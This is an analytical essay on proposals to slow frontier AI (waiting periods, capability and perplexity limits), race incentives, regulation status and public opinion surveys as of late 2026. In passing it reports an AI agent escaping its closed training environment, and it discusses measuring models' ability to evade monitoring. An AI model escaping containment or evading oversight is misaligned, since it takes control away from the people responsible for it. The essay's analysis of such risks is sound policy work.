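- Above certain levels of capability, a company may not train or deploy a model unless its safety and security have improved to match.

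The biggest change since June is that these rules cover companies' internal use of their models. If an unreleased model can help build its successor, a regulator who waits for the release will act too late. Covering internal use also makes the rules much harder to enforce, because internal use, unlike a release, isn't public.

### What a waiting period would do

Amodei suggests a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, during which it won't use a new frontier model for research that makes future models more capable. Work on safety and security can start at once. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, presents the gap between the two figures as a sign of investor pressure to keep up.

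How much time would this gain? During the wait, researchers can keep using the previous model, so they lose only the extra help the new one would have given. If the new model makes research g times as fast as the old one did, a wait of W days delays the next model by

W × (1 − 1/g)

provided that the next model takes longer than W to build. With g at 2, a 14-day wait costs seven days, and a 90-day wait costs 45. The effect adds up if the feedback is strong. The table assumes, quite aggressively, that every model doubles the speed of research, that each needs the same amount of research, and that the first takes six months:

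| Wait | First model | Second | Third | Fourth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 3 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 11.3 months |
| 14 days | 6 months | 3.2 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 11.9 months |
| 60 days | 6 months | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 14.0 months |
| 90 days | 6 months | 4.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 15.0 months |

Anthropic's wait would delay the fourth model by about three weeks, and the proposed legal wait would delay it by about three to four months. Both delays are much shorter than the year or two that Amodei hopes for, so the wait can only be one part of a slowdown. The wait would still rule out the most extreme version of an intelligence explosion, because in any 60-day period only models that existed at the start could do capability research.

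A law would also have to define "significantly more capable". Otherwise a company could train a series of slightly better models, none of which would trigger the wait.

Anthropic's other steps are probably bigger sacrifices. It postponed the initial training of its next model from November until at least January, paused the general release of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improve, and is moving more than 100 technical staff from capability teams to safety and security. If task length doubles every 3.6 months, a six-week delay forgoes about 30% growth. Parekh notes that Anthropic describes the steps as experiments, so it has not promised to keep them.

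### Limits on what models can do

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a different proposal on the same day. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A company could pass each limit only after showing its safeguards were good enough, and the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved.

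This proposal would limit capability until the safety work was done, whereas a waiting period slows the feedback between models. If the safety work took three years, the limit would stay in place for three years, and capability could not grow 1,000-fold in the meantime. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

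They do suggest a measure, which Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had proposed eight days earlier. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N, and perplexity = e^loss

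A model that gave the right tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, the same as if it had guessed among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity is better. The measure has remained useful as models have become too capable for many benchmarks, and companies already calculate it during pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from a huge amount of text.

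In the second stage, reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. Perplexity leaves this stage out, an objection that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The Chinese news site ifeng gives his examples in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's internal capability scale and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

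Kaplan also objects that companies could change their training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. And if a law limited only pretraining, he argues, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to give models unwanted aims. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. His company competes with OpenAI, but the o3 example is convincing regardless of who presents it, and he published Anthropic's own loss figures along with the criticism.

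*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of gaming a perplexity limit. A model that can never produce the letter Z gives zero probability to any token containing it, so its perplexity is infinite, though it might be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick at once, but detecting subtler ones would require an expert to read the training code and data, and perhaps to train the model further to see what it can do.

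Larsen and colleagues worry more about what they call overhang. If a limit stops companies from training better models but they keep finding better algorithms, unused progress accumulates. Suppose algorithms alone would double capability every six months and the limit lasts a year. When it ends, capability could quickly quadruple, and officials who had a year to prepare would have hardly any time to react to the change. Larsen and colleagues therefore suggest also limiting research on pretraining algorithms. They still favour OpenAI's proposal because it would gain time now, and because improving a flawed standard is easier than creating a new one.

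Kaplan would add three measures to perplexity: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly wants at least as much attention given to AI's share of the research and to progress in monitoring. These measures are closer to the danger than perplexity is, but they are much harder to measure, so a regulator using them would lose some precision.

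### Why companies don't slow down alone

Suppose two companies must each decide whether to slow down or race. The first number in each cell is the payoff to company A, the second the payoff to company B, and higher is better:

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows down, A gets 3 by slowing down and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing down and 1 by racing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. They both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both slowed down. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a company in it can sincerely ask for a joint slowdown while it keeps racing.

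OpenAI says it has already slowed down alone, "at a real competitive cost". In September it paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from the closed environment where it was training. Outsiders can't tell how much the pause set the company back.

A law could change the payoffs by penalizing racing. In the table, racing always gains a company 1, so slowing down becomes the better choice if the expected penalty (the chance of getting caught multiplied by the size of the penalty) is above 1. If evaluators catch nine violations in ten, a penalty of 1.2 is enough, but if they catch one in ten, it has to be above 10. This is the main reason evaluators matter so much to Amodei's plan, and probably why he wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law" (quoted in VandeHei and Allen 2026, *AI leaders beg*).

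Verification alone might be enough if companies fear disaster more than the table's payoffs reflect. Suppose racing while the other slows down is worth only 2, because the winner would also suffer if it lost control of its AI. Each company then does better by slowing down if the other does too. If A thinks B will slow down with probability q, slowing down is worth 3q to A and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so A should slow down if q is above one half. Evaluators who can confirm that B is keeping its word could raise q above that threshold without any fine.

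Rivals need only credible yes-or-no answers to questions such as whether a company used its new model for capability research during the first 14 days, so the evaluators would not have to publish trade secrets. But to give those answers, evaluators would need records of how staff and other AI systems had used the model. METR's first assessment of Anthropic was much more limited.

Amodei says some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and a promise to delay better models could closely resemble such an agreement.

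### Who gains and who loses

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. He argues that audits and evaluators are fixed costs that a large company can absorb but a small one can't. If compliance costs $20 million a year, it takes 0.1% of the revenue of a company earning $20 billion and 40% of one earning $50 million. The objection is much weaker against rules that apply only at the frontier, where every company already spends billions. It becomes somewhat stronger if the law defines the frontier by a fixed amount of training compute, because ordinary firms may eventually cross that threshold.

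The exemption for smaller developers has a drawback, because a law that spares them probably can't cover every dangerous model for long. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and strip of safeguards.

Anthropic and OpenAI also have a commercial interest in sounding worried. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* points out that Anthropic's June call for a pause came days after it confidentially filed to go public. To sceptics, warnings that AI is dangerously powerful can sound like advertising. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on November 30, so investors did not seem to mind the slowdown, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

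These motives are a reason to check what the companies do and to let others write the thresholds, but they don't show that the warnings are false. Many of the 1,134 employees would presumably lose money if their employers grew more slowly, and Anthropic has given up at least six weeks in a race where, as Amodei observes, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Some critics think the companies ask for too little. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* argues that Anthropic has understated both the risks and the barriers to controlling them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to Anthropic's theory that a leading company can pull its rivals towards better safety practices. He argues that a company has to build powerful AI quickly to lead, which pushes its rivals to go faster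 too.

### The Chinese competition

The race problem is hardest to solve between countries, because no court can fine both sides. Amodei says the American lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, yet he hopes to gain a year or two. An American slowdown of that length would use up the whole lead unless China also slowed down.

Amodei wants to slow China by tightening controls on chip exports, and he supports three bills in Congress for this purpose. He also wants to negotiate with China. These approaches may conflict, since a government trying to deprive a rival of chips will find it harder to persuade that rival to accept inspections. Jensen Huang opposes Amodei on China and dissented from the September plan, but he has an obvious interest of his own because his company, Nvidia, sells the chips.

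China has shown some interest in common rules. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI. In September 2026 the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline lets each government warn the other but doesn't limit what either may train. A limit would need verification that both trusted, and the most practical method is probably to count chips and check how data centres use them. Chips are easier to find than algorithms because a large training run needs thousands of them in one or a few places.

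### What a delay costs

A slowdown also delays the benefits of AI. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If better AI arrives a year late, a cure that depends on it may also arrive a year late, even if the cure must still go through long clinical trials.

Whether the delay is worthwhile depends mostly on how much it reduces the chance of catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe would destroy 50 years of AI's benefits, each year worth the same. A one-year delay is then worthwhile if it lowers that chance by more than about two percentage points. On these assumptions, anyone who puts the chance below 2% should oppose the delay. Someone who puts it at 20% and thinks a year of safety research would halve it should support the delay, because the chance would fall by 10 points. Neither the chance of catastrophe nor the effect of a year's research is known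 well enough to settle the argument.

The downside of slowing frontier AI is smaller than the doubling times suggest, because existing models would stay in use. Most firms and hospitals have hardly begun to use these models' capabilities, and they could keep learning how during the delay.

### What was binding by December 2026

The American laws in place required companies to disclose information but didn't slow them down. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, and Amodei says Anthropic helped pass a third, Illinois's SB 315.

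President Trump signed an executive order on June 2. According to EM360Tech, it directed federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which companies could give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before trusted partners got them.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Legal penalty for a company |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Law since January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
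| New York's RAISE Act | Law, takes effect in January 2027 | Fines, once in effect |
| Federal early access to models | Voluntary for companies | None |
| White House accord | Voluntary | None |
| Anthropic's evaluators and 14-day wait | Voluntary | None |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days, power to block training | Proposal | None |
| Shared capability limits | Proposal without a first limit | None |

California's maximum fine is small for a company like OpenAI, whose revenue was running at about $20 billion a year by the end of 2025. At that rate, the fine equals 26 minutes of sales, so it would hardly change the incentives to race. VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay. The EU's AI Act had the binding rules closest to what Amodei wants.

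Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, and he opposes any weakening of companies' liability for negligence. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, according to Parekh's *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*. A bill would still need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house. Even if Congress started in January and finished in eight months, as the EU did with its Omnibus, the law would not arrive until September 2027. If task length doubled every 3.6 months, it would by then be five to six times its December 2026 level.

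## What the public expects, hopes and fears

Congress is more likely to pass a law slowing AI if its members think voters want one. Most Americans say they would like AI to develop more slowly, but reports on public opinion often mix up four things: how fast people think AI is moving, how capable they expect it to become, whether they expect it to do good or harm, and whom they trust to manage it. A person's view on one may not predict their view on another, since people who expect very powerful AI may either welcome or dread it.

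### Too fast, and still underestimated

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll by the AP-NORC Center, which the Associated Press runs with a research institute at the University of Chicago. Sixty-four percent of US adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) adds that 27% chose "about right". The pollsters interviewed 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel between September 24 and 28, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Seventy-six percent of Democrats said "too fast", compared with 54% of Republicans.

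The poll came two weeks after Amodei's call for a slowdown, but his essay probably didn't create this opinion. In February, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults, and about two thirds already said AI was advancing too quickly (The Next Web, 2026). The two polls used different questions, so the small difference between their results means little.

People who say AI is moving "too fast" disapprove of its pace, but they can still greatly underestimate it. In the forecasting panel's 2026 survey, the typical member of the public didn't expect AI to manage eight-hour software tasks reliably until 2037, though it can probably do so already. A legislator who follows public opinion might therefore pass a law with the right aim but a deadline years too late.

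### Fifty-two percent more concerned than excited

Pew's best-known question asks how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel. They can answer that they are more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew Research Center (2026) put it to 3,488 US adults between June 22 and 28, with a margin of 1.8 points, and published the results in August. The trend comes from Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*:

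| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all of the increase came between 2022 and 2023, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The share of concerned people has since stayed within two points while METR's time horizon has grown more than 200-fold, so Americans' worry about AI doesn't simply rise with the capability of the latest model.

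Concern about AI among Americans under 30 has kept rising, to 55%, while among older people it rose mainly in the first two years, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Fear of job losses is one likely reason. *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image* (Tangermann, 2026) reports from the same survey that 71% of Americans expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next two decades and 5% expect more.

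More Americans are negative than positive about AI however the question is worded, but the wording greatly changes the size of the gap. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five American surveys that all used random samples. When people could choose a middle answer, as in the Pew and Gallup surveys, only 9% were positive. Quinnipiac University asked 1,397 adults by telephone in March whether AI would do more good or more harm, and 34% said good and 55% said harm. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones by almost six to one in Pew's survey but by only 1.6 to one in Quinnipiac's. A headline about "overwhelming" opposition may therefore depend heavily on how many answers people could choose from.

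In a September Quinnipiac poll, 38% of respondents were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". Roser's conclusion that most Americans believe there is such a risk seems fair, but the poll didn't measure how likely they think it is, since someone who puts the chance at 1% can reasonably be very concerned.

In late 2025, Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans online through the polling company YouGov's panel. Asked for their three biggest hopes for AI, 48% chose curing diseases such as cancer and Alzheimer's, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*, and 36% chose helping people with disabilities. The most common fear was job loss, at 64%. Fulfilling the most popular hope will be slow, because new treatments must pass clinical trials and regulatory review, which are among the slowest institutional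 processes AI faces.

People often feel both hope and fear about AI. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* found that excitement and nervousness were almost equally common worldwide and that many people felt both. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* drew a similar conclusion from interviews with Claude users in 159 countries. One of them, an Israeli lawyer, saved time by having AI review contracts but feared losing the ability to read them unaided. A poll that makes this lawyer choose between "good" and "harm" will miss either the hope or the fear.

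### Whom people trust

In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and a similar share said the same about protecting workers. But 39% said neither major party could do a good job of handling AI. Another 23% trusted the Democratic Party more and 21% trusted the Republican Party more, a difference smaller than the margin of error. Only 31% approved of President Trump's handling of AI.

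People trust AI companies even less. Leodex's *Anthropic Survey* reports that only 15% of respondents to Anthropic's survey trusted the companies to decide how AI is developed and used, compared with 43% who trusted independent experts. This low trust is awkward for the voluntary White House accord, under which companies largely police themselves. The results are somewhat more favorable to Amodei's proposal to put outside evaluators inside the companies, provided the public regards those evaluators as independent.

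Trust in governments to regulate AI varies widely between countries. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, 31% of people in the United States trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed, compared with 81% in Singapore and an average of 54%. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries that the index also cites, a median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. The EU's slow legislation doesn't seem to have reduced trust in it much, at least compared with trust in the United States and China.

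### Why the West worries more

People in most countries feel better about AI than Americans do. Gallup, working with Microsoft, asked adults in 37 countries about their awareness, use, trust, feelings and expectations of AI. More people felt positive than negative in 34 of them, all but the United States, Egypt and Palestine (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Small differences in rank mean little, because Gallup's World Poll usually interviews about 1,000 adults per country, which gives a margin of error of three to five points for each.

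Western countries stood out for worry about AI in Gallup's findings, which Diego-Rosell (2026) presents in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*. In *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, Gault (2026) quotes Diego-Rosell as saying that the Netherlands, Canada, the UK, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta all ranked near the top for worry. Gallup calls this the "Paradox of the Worried West" because many people in these countries use AI often, and frequent users elsewhere tend to trust it more and worry less.

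The paradox is clearer in some of these countries than in others. Microsoft (2026) estimated that 42.2% of people in the UK and 42.1% in the Netherlands used AI in early 2026. The United States, the Western country gloomiest about AI, is a fairly moderate user, ranking 21st with 31.3%.

It is also unclear whether using AI makes people less worried. Diego-Rosell told Gault that Gallup doesn't know whether experience makes people comfortable or comfortable people use AI more. American trends weakly suggest that use doesn't reduce worry. The share of adults who use chatbots rose from about a third in 2024 to 49% in early 2026. If becoming a user made a person 20 percentage points less likely to be mainly concerned, this growth alone should have lowered Pew's figure for mainly concerned adults by about three points, but the figure rose by one. Other events could have offset the effect, but growing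 familiarity has evidently not made Americans less worried so far.

Income is the most obvious explanation for the differences between countries, but there are many exceptions. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026), which covers a separate Pew survey of 37 countries, reports that concern is especially widespread in rich ones. *How People Around the World View AI* (Pew Research Center, 2025) found that about half of adults were mainly concerned in the United States, Italy and Australia, but also in much poorer Brazil. Japan and South Korea are rich, but people there are relatively relaxed. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) found them consistently more comfortable than average with driverless cars and with surgery by robots.

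Low trust in government would explain the American result well, since the United States has the lowest trust and is unusually negative about AI. But the causation could run the other way, because people who dislike AI may be less willing to believe that anyone can regulate it. In some countries, people may also hesitate to tell an interviewer that they distrust their government. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) finds that distrust of AI is concentrated in rich English-speaking countries, which suggests that shared news and arguments may matter too. That wouldn't explain why the Dutch are worried, unless many of them follow the same news in English.

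Exposure to job loss predicts individuals' worry, but only modestly. Anthropic measured Claude users' exposure by how much of the work in their occupations people already do with AI. For every 10 points more exposure, the share who felt their job was threatened rose by 1.3 points. Exposure is worse at predicting differences between countries. Bautista and colleagues report that 82% of adults in the Philippines worried about AI taking over many human jobs within ten years, compared with 68% in the United States and 43% in Finland. The Philippines has a large call-centre industry, which AI could hit hard, but Filipinos were also the most uneasy about driverless cars and robot surgeons, so their worry must extend beyond their own jobs.

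Growth expectations might also help explain why attitudes to AI differ between countries. People who expect their country to get richer might see AI as part of the improvement, while people who expect stagnation might see it as another threat. Actual growth doesn't fit this idea neatly. The American economy has recently grown faster than most other rich economies, yet Americans feel worse about AI than the British or the Dutch. Expected growth might fit better, but none of these surveys tests it directly. Diego-Rosell suggests a simpler possibility for Egypt and Palestine, that people under severe stress react more negatively to many things, including AI.

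All of these are correlations across a few dozen countries that differ in countless ways, and even a perfect explanation of them would leave most of the disagreement about AI unexplained. Bautista and colleagues analysed some 42,000 answers from 29 countries and found that differences between countries account for only 5–7% of the variation in attitudes. For models like theirs, the usual formula for this share is

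v / (v + 3.29)

where v is the variance between countries, measured in log-odds, and 3.29 stands for the variance between individuals. A share of 6% implies a v of 0.21 and a standard deviation of 0.46. If 60% of people worry in an average country, about 70% worry in a country one standard deviation above it and 49% in one that far below. Differences of twenty points between countries are therefore real, but most of the disagreement is between neighbours.

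National surveys are also hard to compare. Lau and Nugroho explain in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that a question that is clear to people in one country can confuse people in another, because awareness and use of AI differ so much. The surveys Bautista and colleagues analyzed also took place at different times between late 2022 and early 2026, so respondents in some countries answered before most people had tried ChatGPT.

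### AI company staff and everyone else

In August 2026, Anthropic asked its own staff and a large sample of Americans mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that the two groups differed enormously about the future. They held similar views about what AI could already do, according to the Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026).

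| Expectation for 2030, unless stated | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI can make a Nobel-level discovery | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of own working time AI could cover | 28% | 75% |
| AI could do at least 80% of own work | 5% | over 50% |
| With AI, a task takes a quarter of the time or less (today) | 26% | 59% |
| US economic growth implied by the median person's answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

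The second and third rows cover only Americans with jobs, and the fourth only those who use AI at work. Sacher and colleagues calculated the growth rates in the last row by putting each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model, rather than asking people to predict the rates. An economy growing at 5.4% a year doubles in about 13 years, and one growing at 17.1% doubles in under four and a half.

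The 10,980 Americans belonged to an online panel that anyone can join, and such panels can produce very misleading results. In one poll Roser cites, 20% of young Americans on such a panel agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% when Pew used a random sample. Anthropic weighted the panel's answers by age, education and income, but weighting doesn't remove people who click at random. The 1,334 staff answered an internal poll, and Anthropic did not weight their answers.

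The public also looks more confident than it is because Sacher and colleagues left out "don't know" answers, which 12% to 21% of the Americans chose, depending on the question. If those answers are counted, the share who expect a Nobel-level discovery falls from 39% to 31–34%. Staff could skip a question but couldn't answer "don't know". None of this comes close to explaining the 52-point gap.

Staff may be both better informed and more biased than the public. They work with AI all day and may see models before the public does, but many of them will become rich if the company succeeds. People who expect little from AI also seldom choose to work there. The public's expectations may be moving slightly closer to the staff's. When the pollsters repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in September, 44% expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, up five points. With samples this large, sampling error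 alone is unlikely to explain the rise. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem that month, but the survey can't show whether the news caused the change.

### Does expecting more mean fearing more?

In both of Anthropic's surveys, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the relationship was about equally strong in the two groups. This is evidence that people who expect more from AI also fear more, at least about jobs. Anthropic's staff expect far more automation, so if both groups connect automation and unemployment in the same way, the staff presumably expect more unemployment too, which suggests that they aren't simply more optimistic.

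Other comparisons, between AI experts and the public, make high expectations look like a source of optimism, because experts generally expect more from AI and are also more hopeful about it. Pew's Eileen Yam, in an interview with Wiblin, described a "night and day" gap between a wary public and AI experts who are mostly very optimistic. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* found in 2025 that most of the public expected AI to eliminate jobs over two decades, while experts were more divided.

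The two results can both be true. Suppose that within each group, every additional 10 points of expected automation makes people a little more afraid, but that experts are much less afraid to begin with because they have secure careers, own shares or enjoy the technology. Experts will then expect more automation than the public and be less afraid, even though an individual expert who raises their forecast becomes more afraid. The difference between the groups is therefore weak evidence about how the public would react if it came to share the experts' forecasts, and the public might well become more afraid.

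The link between education and fear of AI depends on which fear a poll measures. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, people with less education were more likely to be mainly concerned about AI in daily life, but in Anthropic's survey of Americans, fear of job loss rose with education. Well-educated people may find chatbots more familiar and still see that AI does the kind of work they are paid for.

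### What happens when people read a forecast

UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment testing whether messages about AI change people's minds. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to read that human-level AI would arrive by 2026, 2030 or 2060, or to a control group that read no date. People who had read about AI's rapid development predicted that automation might come somewhat sooner, but their economic outlook and their support for policies such as a basic income hardly changed. Concern about unemployment rose modestly, and the increase was detectable only when Menon and Zhang combined the groups that had read a date.

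"Hardly changed" needs a number to go with it. For a yes-or-no question on which opinion is evenly split, the smallest difference an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting is about

2.8 × √(0.25/n₁ + 0.25/n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups. If Menon and Zhang divided their participants into four equal groups of 610, this is 8 percentage points between any two of them, and 6.5 points between the control group and the other three combined. A shift of four points could easily have escaped notice. The experiment therefore rules out a dramatic reaction to short timelines, but a change large enough to swing a close election would be too small for it to find.

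In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described harms it already causes, such as bias, or stressed its benefits. Reading about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which worried them much more whichever headlines they read. This is good evidence against the common complaint that warnings about human extinction draw attention away from discrimination and misinformation.

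The two experiments' results are reasonably consistent. A headline can raise concern about the danger it describes, but a date alone does little to change what people want from the government. Neither experiment tested the effect of expecting AI to become more capable while beliefs about the date and the dangers stay the same, so they don't answer the question raised by Anthropic's surveys.

Both also measured reactions to a short text immediately after people read it. Years of news, a colleague's dismissal or a child's homework may have much larger effects. The 14-point jump in Pew's figures between 2022 and 2023 is far larger than a single paragraph is likely to produce, but there was no control group, so nobody can tell how much of it was due to ChatGPT.

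### Young mathematicians reconsider

People make long commitments based on such expectations. A student who started a doctorate in mathematics in 2021 might have finished in 2026, the year AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem.

In October 2026 three mathematicians at MIT, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, published a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said that over the previous couple of months they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics. More than three quarters said that AI's speed had reduced their motivation for research, according to 凤凰网's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese news report. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) adds that 76.3% expected more difficulty getting an academic post.

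The survey began as a questionnaire within one department, for a letter about the problems AI was causing, and spread from there to other universities, so its 268 respondents were not a random sample. Mathematicians who were upset about AI had more reason to fill it in and pass it on than those who weren't. Even if only half of all young mathematicians had become less likely to stay, the survey would show 70% if that half were 2.3 times as likely to answer as the others. If the true share were 40%, they would have to be 3.5 times as likely. A ratio of 2.3 seems quite plausible, so the survey shows that many young mathematicians are discouraged but not that most are.

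The main question also doesn't measure how much respondents' plans changed. They had to say whether "the probability of you continuing in academic math" had changed (quoted in Romero 2026, *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*), so a fall from 90% to 85% counts the same as a fall from 90% to 10%. People who reported a lower chance of staying may still stay, especially if they answered in a bad month.

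On the other hand, the survey may understate the present mood. Almost everyone answered before OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results on October 6 and before Claude and a mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. That proof consists of about 17 million lines of computer-checked code, and no human understood how it worked when it came out.

Expectations had already changed how the respondents worked. Among those who used AI in their research, more than half said they didn't like using it, yet over 60% paid for a subscription themselves. About 17% of all respondents spent $200 a month on the most expensive version of ChatGPT, which is 6% of a $40,000 annual income. The Chinese report attributes this mainly to fear of falling behind in the race to publish. If so, the spending resembles that in the lawsuits where both sides buy better tools and neither gains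 an advantage.

Romero fears that mathematics will die because students stop studying it, even if AI leaves plenty for people to do. This could happen, because a gloomy forecast can come true when people act on it. Universities need students now so that in ten years they have people who can understand and judge what AI proves. But some of the students who leave may be making a sensible choice, and if the field has fewer jobs, persuading them to stay would not help them.

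### Saving and voting

In economic theory, people should save less if they expect AI to raise their income and more if they fear it will take their job. Suppose a person earns 100 now and wants to spread their spending over two equal periods, with no interest. If they expect AI to raise their income to 140, they should borrow 20 and spend 120 in each period. If they think there is an even chance of earning 100 again or of falling to 40 because AI takes their job, they should save 20, under the standard assumption that each doubling of spending is worth the same to them. Fifteen of that 20 makes up for the lower average income, and the other five protects against the risk.

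Fear of catastrophe, like hope of rapid growth, gives people less reason to save, since the future they would be saving for may not come. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that if investors widely expected either explosive growth or extinction soon, they would save less and real interest rates would rise. In 2025 the US government could still borrow for ten years at about 2% above inflation. That rate is hard to reconcile with a public that acts as if growth were about to reach 5.4%, let alone 17.1%. People may answer a survey question about Nobel-level discoveries without changing how they save for retirement. Direct evidence on households is scarce, so this is an inference from markets and theory.

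The evidence on votes is also indirect. Fortune reports that AI was prominent in some of the 2026 midterm campaigns, mostly through disputes over data centres. But an opinion most voters share doesn't help either party unless voters trust one of them more. If AI had been the deciding issue for one voter in twenty, and those voters had split 23 to 21, like the public's trust in the two parties, the Democrats would have gained about 0.2 percentage points nationally. With a split of 30 to 14, they would have gained 1.8 points, enough to decide a close race.

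Each party therefore has something to gain by winning the public's trust on AI, and opinion shows signs of dividing by party. In Pew's June survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI. The gap is still small, and majorities in both parties want the government to keep AI under human control. This shared concern could help a law pass, but if one party becomes closely identified with the issue, the other may start to oppose measures its voters now support, and institutions would take even longer to adapt to AI.
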